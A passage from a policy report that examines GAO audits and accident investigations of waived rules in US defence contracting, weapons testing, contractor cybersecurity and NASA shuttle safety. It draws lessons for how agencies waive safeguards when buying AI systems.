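The $13.2 billion is also a minimum. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs spy satellites, told GAO that they used the exception for all their contracting. None of the Pentagon's four intelligence agencies, including these two, appeared in the federal procurement database, and three had reporting waivers. The military's most secret programmes were mostly missing as well. Some Pentagon officials did not know that an office could leave out an individual contract, while others assumed that every contract under the exception was absent. OMB's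 AI inventory has the same omissions.

GAO recommended that the department specify when offices must report sensitive but unclassified contracts and who may exempt them from reporting. The department partly agreed but later stopped answering requests for updates, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

Use of the urgency exception seems to have fallen as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down, as contracting officials had told GAO to expect. The Defense Department spent about $5 billion a year under the exception in fiscal 2007 to 2010 and about $4 billion a year in 2010 to 2012. In fiscal 2013 the whole government spent about $3 billion under the exception, roughly 2% of the money awarded without competition. The totals come from different analyses, so the trend is approximate, but it is consistent with officials mostly using the exception for real emergencies.

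Those are the newest totals in GAO's audits of the two exceptions, and they describe a wartime department more than a decade ago. GAO's *Information Technology* (2018) is closer to AI purchases. It examines a random sample of IT contracts and orders that the defence, homeland security and health departments awarded without competition in fiscal 2016. Unlike the other samples, this one supports estimates for the three departments as a whole. Officials cited a single capable source in nearly 60% of cases and a programme for small disadvantaged businesses in about 26%. All other grounds, including urgency and national security, together accounted for about 16%.

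### One approval for many contracts

Contracts that relied on class justifications accounted for $3.3 billion of the $3.4 billion in the 27 military files. One Air Force class justification had a ceiling of about $8.7 billion over seven years. Because a class justification was already in place, an Air Force office could award a $915 million aircraft support contract without competition and without seeking the senior procurement executive's approval, which a justification for that contract alone would have required.

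The individual contracts that GAO read under another class justification typically stated that only one firm could meet the need, even though the justification listed about 40 firms and so appeared to allow limited competition.

Officials had a fair defence of class justifications. One office described an individual justification, under a different exception, that was still waiting for approval seven months after it was started. Without class justifications, officials would also have to write much the same justification repeatedly for equipment that stays in service for decades. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2014) supports this. Of the 65 class justifications from fiscal 2009 to 2013 that it reviewed, 50 covered specific weapon systems and 59 cited a single capable source.

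The same review shows that a single justification can cover billions of dollars or many years of work. Sixteen of the 55 justifications with a known value covered more than $1 billion each, and the largest covered $19 billion. The longest ran for 12 years. Of the 63 justifications that GAO could assess for future plans, only 11 included plans to open any of the work to competition.

Only one of the 65 class justifications that GAO found cited national security. It covered Big Safari, an Air Force programme for aircraft and specialised mission equipment, and had an estimated value of $15.2 billion. That is more than the Defense Department's total recorded spending under the national security exception from 2007 to 2010, although the Air Force may never spend the full estimate. GAO found the documents through a public website and its own earlier work, so its sample probably under-represents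 secret programmes. Nobody knows how many contracts rest on class justifications, because the procurement database does not track them.

Officials can also keep using a class justification for years after it was written. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2013) includes three contracts awarded under class justifications that were five or six years old. Each contracting officer had to confirm that the new contract fell within the justification's scope, but some files contained no explicit statement that anyone had done so.

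To restore some scrutiny, the Air Force required the senior procurement executive to review every contract over $85.5 million under a new class justification for an intelligence and surveillance office. GAO asked the department to find out whether this helped, and to extend it if so. The Air Force later reported that officials had still not opened the contracts to competition, mainly because the manufacturers owned the technical data. An agency that has built its work around one vendor's AI model may likewise have no second supplier when a waiver comes up for review.

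### Competition inside the exception

Contracts that drew only one offer made up 84% of the military services' spending under the national security exception. Of the 27 contracts GAO reviewed, only one received more than one offer. Fourteen were follow-ons to earlier contracts, and 12 of those went to the company already doing the work. Officials attributed the lack of competition to the small number of firms with the right clearances, incumbents' control of technical data, and the lack of any secure way to advertise.

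The NSA and the NRO used the exception for all their contracting, yet they reported much more competition. The NSA said it awarded 60% to 69% of its contract money competitively each year, and the NRO's figure ranged from 27% to 66%. Both had built secure registers of potential suppliers, with about 1,200 cleared firms in the NRO's and about 9,300 in the NSA's. The Defense Intelligence Agency used the NSA's register for one contract, asked 11 companies for offers and received five.

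These figures should be read with some caution, because GAO could not check the agencies' data and the agencies chose the five files it read. Still, an exception can cover every contract an agency signs without ending competition. The result depended on whether the agency had built a way to pursue the rule's purpose in secret. Similarly, an agency that cannot publish its AI tests could use testers with security clearances to run them.

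GAO recommended that the military services get access to such registers, and that partly happened. The NSA opened its register to the department over a classified network, but GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

### What a valid justification can leave out

Every military justification that GAO read in 2012 met the FAR's requirements. However, 12 of the 27 contract files contained no record of market research, and some of the others contained little about what the research had found. The FAR's 12 required elements apply to the text of the justification, which can describe research, or give a reason for skipping it, even when the file contains nothing that would let a reader check.

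In its 2013 review, GAO looked more closely at officials' reasoning, examining 59 justifications for 55 Defense Department awards. Officials had written no justification for one other award. Some of the justifications were thorough. For a $647.8 million missile contract, the Air Force calculated that buying the technical data and setting up a second manufacturer would cost $750 million. The Missile Defense Agency's justifications for two radar awards included a six-step process for determining whether it could open the next ones to competition.

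Justifications for cheaper contracts, which only the contracting officer had to certify, were usually less detailed. Some were forms on which the officer ticked boxes beside standard wording, and officers did not always use the space for explanation. The Army bought $200,000 of a dental gold alloy from one source although it had written in its justification that six alloys might be suitable. Officials had a reasonable explanation, that a new alloy would have required new methods of making dental work, but they gave it only when the auditors asked. For a $312,000 purchase of IT equipment, the Army cited a statutory exception that the facts did not support. It acknowledged in the justification that other manufacturers existed and wrote that the users wanted to keep their current one.

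In the 2014 urgency audit, 23 of 34 justifications quantified the harm from delay in money or time, and the other 11 were vague. For example, when the State Department bought telecommunications support for a meeting of foreign leaders, it praised the vendor's experience but did not say what harm a delay would cause. Three justifications lacked the required signature, including one for a $130 million Air Force award. Officials also posted some justifications late and failed to show that they had posted others.

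None of these samples supports a percentage for the whole government. GAO picked many of the largest contracts, which get the closest internal review, so typical files may be worse. In 2013 it also excluded awards with classified justifications, so the review offers little evidence about the reasoning in those cases. The auditors checked whether an official had stated a reason and whether the file supported it, but they did not try to judge whether each exception was right. Documentation alone can't settle that question, because officials can document a poor judgement well or, as in the dental alloy case, a sound one badly.

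That distinction would matter more for AI. An outsider can check a claim that only one company makes a part by asking other companies, but only the agency has the facts needed to check a claim that testing would impede critical operations.

### Urgent contracts and the one-year limit

GAO's audit of the urgency exception covered the Defense Department, the State Department and the U.S. Agency for International Development. GAO chose 62 contracts listed under urgency in the procurement database, but only 34 had actually used the exception.

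Many of the emergencies were real. Sixteen of the contracts, worth $1.2 billion, met combat needs such as surveillance and protection against roadside bombs, and many of the systems reached the field 3 to 20 months after the department identified the need. Another 12 were bridge contracts, which keep a service going until the agency can award the next competitive contract. The State Department, citing the health and safety of 4,200 staff, used one at its Baghdad embassy after a protest blocked the new maintenance contract.

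The exception worked badly when officials used it to buy technology that did not yet exist. The Air Force Research Laboratory warned twice that the Blue Devil surveillance airship was unsuitable for rapid fielding. In March 2011 the Air Force nevertheless awarded an $86.2 million contract on grounds of urgency, for delivery the following January. It cancelled the project in June 2012 after spending more than $149 million, without fielding the airship. The Army, however, fielded 29 surveillance balloons within ten months because it relied on existing technology. An urgent request for a new AI system could easily depend on technology that does not yet exist, as the airship did.

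Ten of the 34 contracts ran for more than a year, and none of the ten had the required determination of exceptional circumstances. Two were longer than a year from the start. Officials later extended the other eight, mostly because they thought each extension was a separate action and the limit applied only to the original award. The FAR was unclear on this point, and other officials told GAO that they thought the periods should count together.

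The State Department hired guards in Afghanistan for a year, at an estimated $100 million, while a new contractor prepared to take over. The new contractor was not ready in time, so the department used a standard clause to add six months and $78 million. The Army needed 513 armoured vehicles and bought the first 73 under the urgency exception for $85.1 million, just below the level that would have required the senior procurement executive's approval. It bought the rest three months later, saying that only one firm could supply them.

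The Navy signed a $30 million contract for training and support on a surveillance system, then modified it seven times, raising its value to more than $109 million. Four of the modifications were for $12 million each, so a competition advocate could approve them. A contract that started at $109 million would have needed approval from the senior procurement executive.

An agency could keep buying under urgent contracts by awarding one after another. Starting in 2004, the Army gave one company six urgent contracts for a balloon surveillance system. The senior procurement executive approved one of them nearly a year late, on the condition that the Army open all related future purchases to competition, but the Army had already awarded the next one. It later gave the company a three-year, $306 million contract without competition because it did not own the technical data, although it had identified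 six capable suppliers in 2011.

DoD, GSA, and NASA, the three agencies that write the FAR, responded to the audit with a proposed rule, *Clarification on Justification for Urgent Noncompetitive Awards Exceeding One Year* (2014). It would count all options towards the one-year limit and require a separate determination for any later modification that took a contract past it, with a new determination for each further extension. GAO reports that a final rule followed in July 2015. The Defense Department also told contracting officers to alert management when an urgent contract grew beyond its original value.

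GAO then closed its recommendations as implemented. This confirms that the text changed, but checking whether officials now ask for the determination would require a new sample of files.

The 2018 IT review gives some reason for doubt, although the contracts it covered rested on various grounds and many were outside the one-year rule. GAO examined 15 bridge contracts in detail and, in nine cases, found additional bridges for the same work that did not appear in the documents approving officials saw. CBP used bridges for IT engineering and operations services for 25 months, at an estimated $23.6 million, and the National Institutes of Health used them for text-mining software for 77 months. An official who approved only the latest extension might not have known how long the work had already been running on bridges.

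A one-year limit on AI waivers would therefore need to specify how renewals count toward it. NSPM-11's one-year limit on exceptions for vendors does not specify this, and neither did the FAR before 2015.

### Errors in the record

The procurement database, the main source for counting exceptions, was often wrong. The 28 contracts that GAO discarded from its urgency sample had used other procedures. Twenty were small purchases under simplified rules, including drapes and holiday gifts. Two were Air Force contracts that had used the national security exception, so the database overcounted urgency exceptions and undercounted national security ones.

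In its 2018 IT review, GAO found that contracting officers had miscoded 22 of 41 orders as noncompetitive when agencies had awarded them competitively. It concluded that it could not rely on the competition data for about $3 billion a year in IT orders. In 2013, GAO had found the opposite error in six awards, which officials had listed as competitive when they were not. Because the errors run in both directions, a simple correction cannot fix the data.

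The errors distort the spending totals less than the counts. GAO left purchases under $150,000 out of its urgency totals, which removed most of the mistakes it had found. When it checked a further sample for the national security audit, only 6% of the contracts listed the wrong ground. The finding that officials rarely cite either exception is therefore fairly reliable, at least for unclassified spending, but a count of urgent contracts would be misleading.

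AI inventories and waiver reports also depend on agencies' own reporting. Most errors in the procurement data seem to have come from confusion and careless entry rather than concealment, but an overseer could not have known that without reading the files.

### The rewrite of 2025 and 2026

The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, has since rewritten the rules that GAO was auditing against, in what the administration calls the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul. The council first issued interim text that agencies could adopt, and posted the part on competition on 27 June 2025 (*New Model Deviation Text Posted*, 2025). Formal proposed rules followed in June 2026, with comments due by 23 July (American Subcontractors Association, *FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, 2026).

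The basic duties remain. Schwabe's *Redline 48 CFR FAR Part 6* (2025), a marked-up comparison, shows all seven exceptions, renumbered, and a section on what a justification must contain. The law firm Thompson Hine's *FAR Part 6* notes that one of the three remaining subparts deals only with publicly posting justifications. Agencies would also still post awards on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, but would no longer have to publicly announce awards above $5.5 million, according to the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026).

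Lawyers and academics disagree about how much the changes matter. Fox Rothschild's *FAR 2.0 Update* (2025) says that the interim text dropped some non-statutory justification requirements for sole-source contracts, but expects little effect on purchasing. Ward & Berry's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Continues to Progress* likewise sees no substantive change in competition policy. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) predicts that exceptions will become easier to justify and more common.

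The approval levels partly support the university's prediction. Under the proposed rule, a contracting officer at the Defense Department, NASA or the Coast Guard could approve a sole-source award of up to $10 million, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The limit for other agencies would be $900,000. In 2014 the limit was $650,000. Congress chose the increase in the defence act for fiscal 2026.

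The change would spare officials some of the delays they described to GAO, and it fits OMB's (2026) view that purchasing should not be judged by "how well people navigate paperwork". But many more defence contracts would need only the contracting officer's signature, and GAO found in 2013 that contracts in this group had the thinnest justifications. A good deal of AI software probably costs less than $10 million, which would put it in this group.

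## Audits of waived testing, cybersecurity and sourcing rules

Rules on testing, contractors' cybersecurity and where parts come from protect people more than money, so they are closer than competition rules to the safeguards that agencies now attach to AI. Most waivers of these rules also have stricter conditions than the exceptions to competitive bidding. Auditors have worried less about the waivers than about the ways officials can avoid needing a waiver.

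### Operational and live-fire tests

Two statutes stop the Pentagon from producing a major weapon in quantity before it knows whether the weapon works. One bars a programme from going beyond small initial batches until it has finished operational tests, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in combat-like conditions. The other requires live-fire tests, in which testers fire real munitions at a vehicle, ship or aircraft equipped for battle to learn whether it and its crew would survive.

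The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the military services, approves operational test plans and reports results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests, according to a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

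Only the live-fire statute has a general waiver. The Secretary of Defense may excuse a weapon from full-scale tests by certifying to Congress that they would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical", but must explain how the department will judge the weapon's survivability instead. The F-22 fighter was a reasonable candidate because firing at a complete aircraft could destroy it. A National Research Council committee that studied the question for Congress supported a waiver in 1995.

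The Secretary must normally certify before full-scale development begins, so a manager whose programme is already running late cannot use the waiver to catch up. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can't help either, because it cannot waive requirements set by statute. The manager would need a route to which the statutes do not apply.

### Avoiding tests without a waiver

Congress created one such route in 2015, the middle tier of acquisition, for building prototypes or producing weapons from proven technology within about five years. It also excluded middle-tier programmes, whatever their cost, from the legal category of major defence programmes, to which the operational-test statute applies.

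The test office can still choose to oversee a middle-tier programme, and in fiscal 2024 Congress gave it $10.6 million to oversee more of them. As of February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts (Defense News, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). The office's action officers, who each follow particular weapons, told GAO auditors they were concerned that the military services could use the pathway to avoid some operational and live-fire tests (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 30 June 2026).

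This would let a service avoid a test without a waiver. To skip a live-fire test on a major programme, a service has to persuade the Secretary to certify to Congress that the test is impractical, and the department must offer another way of assessing the weapon. If the service puts the same weapon on the middle-tier pathway instead, it makes a management decision about schedule. It does not have to say that it is giving up a test, and Congress receives no certification to question. In the terms used for AI rules, the pathway is an exclusion that the buyer can choose.

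GAO reported action officers' fear that services choose the pathway to avoid a test, but it did not count how many had done so. Many middle-tier efforts are prototypes that may never reach troops, and the services can test weapons that the office does not oversee. Defense News notes that the report identifies no case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected defect. However, the office that looks for defects follows one effort in seven, so the absence of known cases is weak reassurance.

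In May 2025 Hegseth also cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ordered it to eliminate work that no statute required. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time. The authorised number had risen to 45 by January 2026.

| Fiscal year | Programmes on the oversight list |
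|---|---|
| 2021 | 237 |
| 2022 | 243 |
| 2023 | 266 |
| 2024 | 265 |
| 2025 | 173 |

The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The office decided that others no longer needed watching, but those decisions are hard to separate from the cuts, because an office with a quarter of its former staff has good reason to conclude that a programme needs less attention.

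The remaining action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, including some in unfamiliar fields. The order also ended the office's contractor support, and its staff lost access to contractor-managed test data for about two months.

These changes reduced scrutiny without altering either statute, and they would not show up in a waiver rate for live-fire tests. The public also has less information, because the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office. The letter's signatories want the cuts reversed.

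Hegseth openly defended this trade in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The position is coherent, but the department measures operational risk mainly through operational tests, so cutting them back makes it harder to find out whether that risk has fallen.

GAO also disputes the assumption that testing and speed conflict. A separate report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), compares Pentagon policy with the methods of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers from the start, test in repeated small rounds and collect user feedback throughout. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent needs included some of these practices, but its policies for the middle tier and major programmes mostly did not. Its policies for the most urgent purchases were therefore closer to good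 testing practice than its policies for other fast purchases. The department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and rejected one. All 13 were still open in March 2026.

### Certifying contractors' cybersecurity

About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, and many keep sensitive government information on their own computers. Their contracts have required them to protect it since 2016, but in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that companies were not doing so consistently. The Pentagon responded by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which adds few new security rules but checks whether companies follow the existing ones.

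GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels:

| Level | Information the company handles | Security requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for release | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside assessor every three years, or the company itself if the information is not defence-related |
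| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 134 | The Defense Department's own assessors, every three years |

A January 2025 memorandum set out how to waive the assessments. A programme manager, or the office that needs the product, may ask for a waiver if market research suggests that the requirement would limit competition or delay "mission critical capabilities". The acquisition executive of the military service or defence agency decides, and one approval can cover a single purchase or a whole class of purchases. *CMMC Update*, a consultant's newsletter, quotes the memorandum as reserving waivers for "rare circumstances" and notes that officials must report on them every quarter (Snodgrass, 2025). Officials cannot waive a company's assessment of itself.

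A company excused from an outside assessment must still meet all 110 requirements. This is better than waiving the safeguard itself, as the civilian AI clause allows. But the department created CMMC because companies had neglected the same requirements when nobody checked. Waiving the assessment therefore weakens the requirements too, and nobody can measure by how much without an assessment.

GAO mainly criticised the department for relying on waivers to solve a planning problem. The scheme depended on private assessors, and by December 2025 only 92 firms were authorised to carry out Level 2 assessments. Programme officials told the auditors that if outside factors such as a shortage of assessors caused problems, the department could waive assessments in whole or in part.

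GAO answered that waivers would not increase the number of assessors. Waivers also would not cover every case, because the memorandum called them inappropriate for work that only contractors with security clearances could perform. Subcontractors on that work would still need certificates even if they could not find an assessor. Frequent waivers could also undermine the scheme's purpose of verifying compliance.

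This was a forecast, since the department did not plan to require outside assessments generally until 10 November 2026 and there was little waiver history to audit when the report came out in March. The department agreed to document the outside factors that threatened the scheme and to plan for them.

On 13 July 2026 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued a memorandum suspending the second phase of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would have introduced outside assessments. A companion memorandum told contracting officers to remove the assessment requirement from invitations to bid and from existing contracts, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). Neither memorandum depended on a finding about any particular contract, and together they had an effect that might otherwise have taken thousands of individual waivers.

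In the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), Chief Information Officer Kirsten Davies gave cost and delay as the reasons and said there were too few assessors to finish the work by November. GAO had described this shortage four months earlier.

Assessments were a real cost for small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the defence supply base. The department itself had put the cost of an assessment at up to $117,768. More than half of those who answered its request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), though most of them presumably had to pay for the assessments. Davies also argued that a check at one point in time is a poor defence against fast-changing threats. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has its own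 interest in the outcome, replied that there was no substitute for outside verification and that self-assessment had already failed. The 2019 audit supports its claim about self-assessment.

Companies must still assess themselves, and the government will also carry out some checks. By late October the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for the scheme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

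An AI rule that relied on outside evaluators could fail in the same way. If evaluators are scarce when the rule takes effect, officials will have to choose between stopping purchases and exempting most of them. They may then abandon the requirement because so few companies can meet it, even if the safeguard is sound.

### Chinese magnets in the F-35

US law requires that the specialty metals in military aircraft, including the alloys in some powerful magnets, come from the United States or certain allied countries. The aim is to keep weapons from depending on a rival's supplies. The Pentagon has waived this rule for the F-35 fighter more than once.

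Frank Kendall, then the department's chief weapons buyer, signed waivers in 2012 and 2013 after suppliers found Chinese magnets in the aircraft's radar and other equipment. Reuters revealed the waivers in January 2014 and reported that Northrop Grumman and Honeywell were involved. The department judged that replacing cheap magnets in aircraft already built would cost millions of dollars and delay the programme.

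The problem recurred in 2022 in a different component. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, told the department that a magnet in a Honeywell-made power unit contained a Chinese alloy. The department stopped accepting new jets in September. On 7 October William LaPlante, whose post had replaced Kendall's, signed a waiver on the grounds that accepting the aircraft was necessary for national security. The programme office said that the magnet carried no information and posed no risk to safety or performance.

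Each decision was defensible on its own. The waiver clause is also among the better drafted in defence purchasing. A senior official must sign the waiver, tell Congress, and specify how many items it covers and for how long. LaPlante's waiver covered 126 aircraft, with a final delivery date in October 2023. None of the American waivers of AI safeguards has to state a quantity, although a cap on users or searches would be easy to write.

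The clause did not prevent a recurrence. Both times, the department learned of the magnets from contractors after aircraft had been built, when refusing the jets would have been far more costly than accepting the breach. The Chinese material had entered through lower-tier suppliers that the department did not deal with directly. A waiver allows the department to accept the aircraft but does not fix the supply chain. In 2014, GAO examined specialty-metal waivers and recommended that the department share more information about them so that suppliers could avoid repeating mistakes.

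AI systems have similar layers. An agency may buy one company's product, which relies on a second company's model, trained on data gathered by a third. If the agency discovers a prohibited component only after its staff depend on the product, the official considering a waiver will face much the same choice as Kendall and LaPlante did.

### Certified cost data

Pricing rules protect money, but they also show what happens when lawmakers repeatedly narrow a requirement. Since 1962, the law now known as the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data statute has required some contractors to certify that the cost information they give the government is accurate, complete and current. If the information is defective, the government can recover the resulting overcharge. The data are most useful when only one company can supply a product, because the government has no rival offers to compare.

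The head of a purchasing organisation may waive the requirement in exceptional cases, but must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. GAO reviewed a group of large waivers in 2002 and concluded that the department needed better guidance on when to grant them. In the defence act for fiscal 2003, Congress then allowed waivers only when the department could not reasonably obtain the product without one, could establish a fair price in another way, and could demonstrate the waiver's benefits. This is one of the clearest examples of an audit leading to a tighter waiver clause.

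Most contracts escape the rule without a waiver. *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025) describes two larger gaps. One is an exemption for contracts below a price threshold, which Congress had raised from $100,000 in 1962 to $2 million by the time the paper was written. Both chambers were then proposing $10 million, and the final act for fiscal 2026 adopted that figure. The spare-parts supplier TransDigm arranged for 95% of its military contracts between January 2017 and June 2019 to fall below the threshold. The Pentagon's inspector general found that this and other gaps in the law had helped the company earn $20.8 million in excess profit.

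The other opening is the exemption for commercial products, which now extends to products "of a type" that the public uses. Toh and Gledhill note that the Army has bought licences for Palantir's Maven Smart System as a commercial product, even though the Army's version handles classified information. The system uses AI to analyse sensor data for commanders. Toh and Gledhill work for policy organisations that favour tighter oversight, but they concede that the military should keep room to fail when it tries new technology. There is also a good reason for the exemption, since companies with large civilian markets may refuse to sell to a customer that demands to inspect their accounts. But the exemption makes most sense where a public market has already set the price, and mission-control software for armies has few civilian buyers.

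An official who wants to avoid certified data therefore rarely has to meet the three conditions that Congress placed on the waiver in 2003. Those conditions did not change how products are classified, and much of the AI spending falls under that classification.

### Mine-resistant vehicles in Iraq

The best case for relaxing the usual order of testing and production is the mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicle, or MRAP, a heavy truck whose V-shaped hull deflects blasts from below. Roadside bombs were killing many American troops in Iraq, and existing vehicles, including armoured Humvees, protected them poorly.

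The Pentagon ordered vehicles from nine companies in January 2007, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the programme the department's highest purchasing priority that May. The department tested, built and fielded the vehicles at the same time instead of finishing tests before mass production. By July 2009, when an ordinary programme might still have been in development, manufacturers had produced about 16,000 vehicles and nearly 14,000 had reached Iraq and Afghanistan, according to GAO's testimony to Congress that October.

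GAO judged the results very good overall and credited decisions that reduced the risk of moving so fast. The department used proven technology, which the Blue Devil airship had lacked, and kept its requirements to a minimum. It bought from several manufacturers so that one bad design could not stop the programme, and the government took charge of fitting radios and other equipment.

Because of the overlap, tests showed problems with reliability, mobility and safety after production had begun, and the department had to pay to modify vehicles it had already bought. It also had to maintain several models with different parts, at a long-term cost it could not yet estimate. Spending had passed $20 billion by 2009.

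The size of the benefit is less certain. Military leaders reported much lower casualty rates in MRAPs than in Humvees. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared units' casualties before and after they received new vehicles, and argued in 2012 that MRAPs saved no more lives than medium-armoured vehicles costing about a third as much. Their comparison is fairer than raw casualty rates, because commanders did not assign vehicles to missions at random. But it concerns which vehicles the department should have bought, and is little evidence against testing and building at the same time.

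Under that method, testers kept blasting and driving the vehicles while others were in use, and engineers used the results to modify those in the field. This resembles the EU's permission to finish a conformity assessment late more than it resembles an American waiver of an AI safeguard, which does not oblige the agency to carry out the missing test afterwards. The method works best when a defect can be repaired before it does much harm. A software update can correct a faulty face-matching tool faster than a workshop can rebuild a suspension, but it cannot reverse an arrest already made because of the tool's error.

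Testing rules did not cause the worst delay either. Marines in Iraq asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles in February 2005, nearly two years before the main contracts. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2008 that the Marine Corps command responsible for such requests had stopped processing this one. Because nobody had ordered the vehicles, waiving every test would not have brought them any sooner.

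## Accident investigations where safety rules had been waived

Auditors can see whether an official gave a reason for a waiver, but they rarely learn how the waiver affected people. Accident investigators can learn this because they start from the damage and work back through the decisions that led to it. They can also explain how a safeguard disappears when no single decision removes it. However, they can't determine how often waivers are dangerous, because waivers that did no harm leave no accident to investigate.

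### The seals on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets, where rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the gap.

NASA required a backup for any part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Each joint between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets had two O-rings to seal it, but by December 1982 NASA had concluded that it couldn't rely on the second if the first failed. It reclassified the joint as having no backup, and in March 1983 its headquarters waived the backup requirement so that flights could continue.

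NASA added a more specific safeguard in July 1985, after engineers found erosion on a second ring from an earlier flight, which meant that the first had failed. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), this was a launch constraint on the next flight and all later ones, which barred each launch until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed the constraint and then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. He reasoned from tests and analysis that the rings could tolerate the erosion. The two senior officials above him in the launch approval chain did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

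Each safe return made the next waiver look more justified than it was. If the seals had a 4% chance of failing disastrously on any flight, six flights in a row would still succeed about 78% of the time, and 24 in a row, the number the shuttle had completed before the Challenger accident, about 38% of the time. Neither run is long enough to show that a joint is safe rather than likely to fail fatally soon.

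In a teleconference the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather could stiffen the rings. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, describes how company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected their calls for a delay. The Presidential Commission noted with some surprise that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference. A safety office with a vote on Mulloy's waivers might have asked why he kept waiving a formal bar on launching.

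### Columbia and its 3,233 waivers

NASA lost a second shuttle on 1 February 2003, when Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth with seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing.

NASA's design rules did not allow the external tank to shed debris that could hit the space shuttle, but insulating foam had come off the tank on most flights for which there were pictures. In October 2002 a large piece struck one of the boosters. Managers chose not to record it as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to deal with the problem before the next launch. They assigned a study instead, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia had launched. In the terms used for AI rules, managers had reclassified the problem, and nobody had to sign a waiver.

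The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had waived its requirements for 3,233 of them (77%), and more than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. The board cited these figures as a sign that NASA was not watching how its risks changed, but it did not trace the accident to a neglected waiver.

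Some of the waivers, which covered 77% of critical items, were unavoidable. A shuttle can't carry a spare wing, so a rule demanding backups was bound to produce waivers, and writing them down was more honest than pretending that the parts complied. But when so many critical items have a waiver, it no longer shows which ones need attention. The ten-year gap is harder to defend, because in that time parts age and engineers learn more about how they fail.

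Waivers often do no visible harm. Through Columbia's last flight, the shuttle flew 113 missions under a changing set of waivers, and 111 of them brought their crews home. That record doesn't prove the waivers were sound, just as six good flights did not prove the O-rings were. But nobody can tell from the two accidents alone how often waivers lead to harm.

### Normalization of deviance

The best-known name for this pattern is the normalization of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, summarises it as people gradually coming to treat as normal what they once saw as an anomaly.

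NASA's designers had expected no erosion of the O-rings. When some appeared, engineers analysed it, found a margin of safety and accepted it. The next case was easier to accept because they compared it with what had already flown rather than with the original design. Vaughan argued that the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures throughout. If she is right, a waiver process can remove a safeguard even when everyone fills in the forms honestly.

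Others blame particular managers. According to *Power to Explore*, the Rogers Commission blamed managers at Marshall and Thiokol for failing to warn senior shuttle officials of a danger in the joints that they knew or should have known about. Thiokol engineers who had opposed the launch, such as Roger Boisjoly, also held individuals responsible. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Sending every waiver to a more senior official would help if managers kept bad news to themselves, but if everyone had come to see the erosion as normal, that official would probably have accepted it too.

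The theory is also easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Engineers often learn that an anomaly is harmless and rightly stop worrying about it, and nobody calls that deviance. Columbia is not an independent test of the theory, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that applies it. But reviewers can use one part of her account before an accident, by checking whether a waiver compares the risk with the original requirement or only with the last waiver.

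### Expired certificates in Japan

Two US Navy destroyers based in Japan collided with merchant ships in 2017. Seven sailors died on the USS Fitzgerald in June, and ten on the USS John S. McCain in August.

The Navy periodically certifies its crews in seamanship and in each kind of warfare. In testimony to Congress that September, GAO reported that 37% of the warfare certifications held by cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June. More than two-thirds of those had expired at least five months earlier. The expired share was more than five times what GAO had reported in 2015, when it also warned that these ships had no dedicated training periods. Ships based in the United States trained before they deployed, while those in Japan fitted training around operations.

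A Navy ship with an expired certificate could keep sailing under a risk assessment and mitigation plan, which worked as a waiver by setting out the lapse and what the ship would do about it. Any one of these plans might have been sensible, since the Navy had urgent work in the western Pacific and a crew can still be competent after a certificate expires. But each plan dealt with only one ship's lapse, and the danger came from the number of lapses. In its *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), the Navy concluded that risk had built up so gradually that people no longer noticed that their system for judging readiness had stopped working. After the collisions, it cancelled the plans and assessed the ships in Japan one by one.

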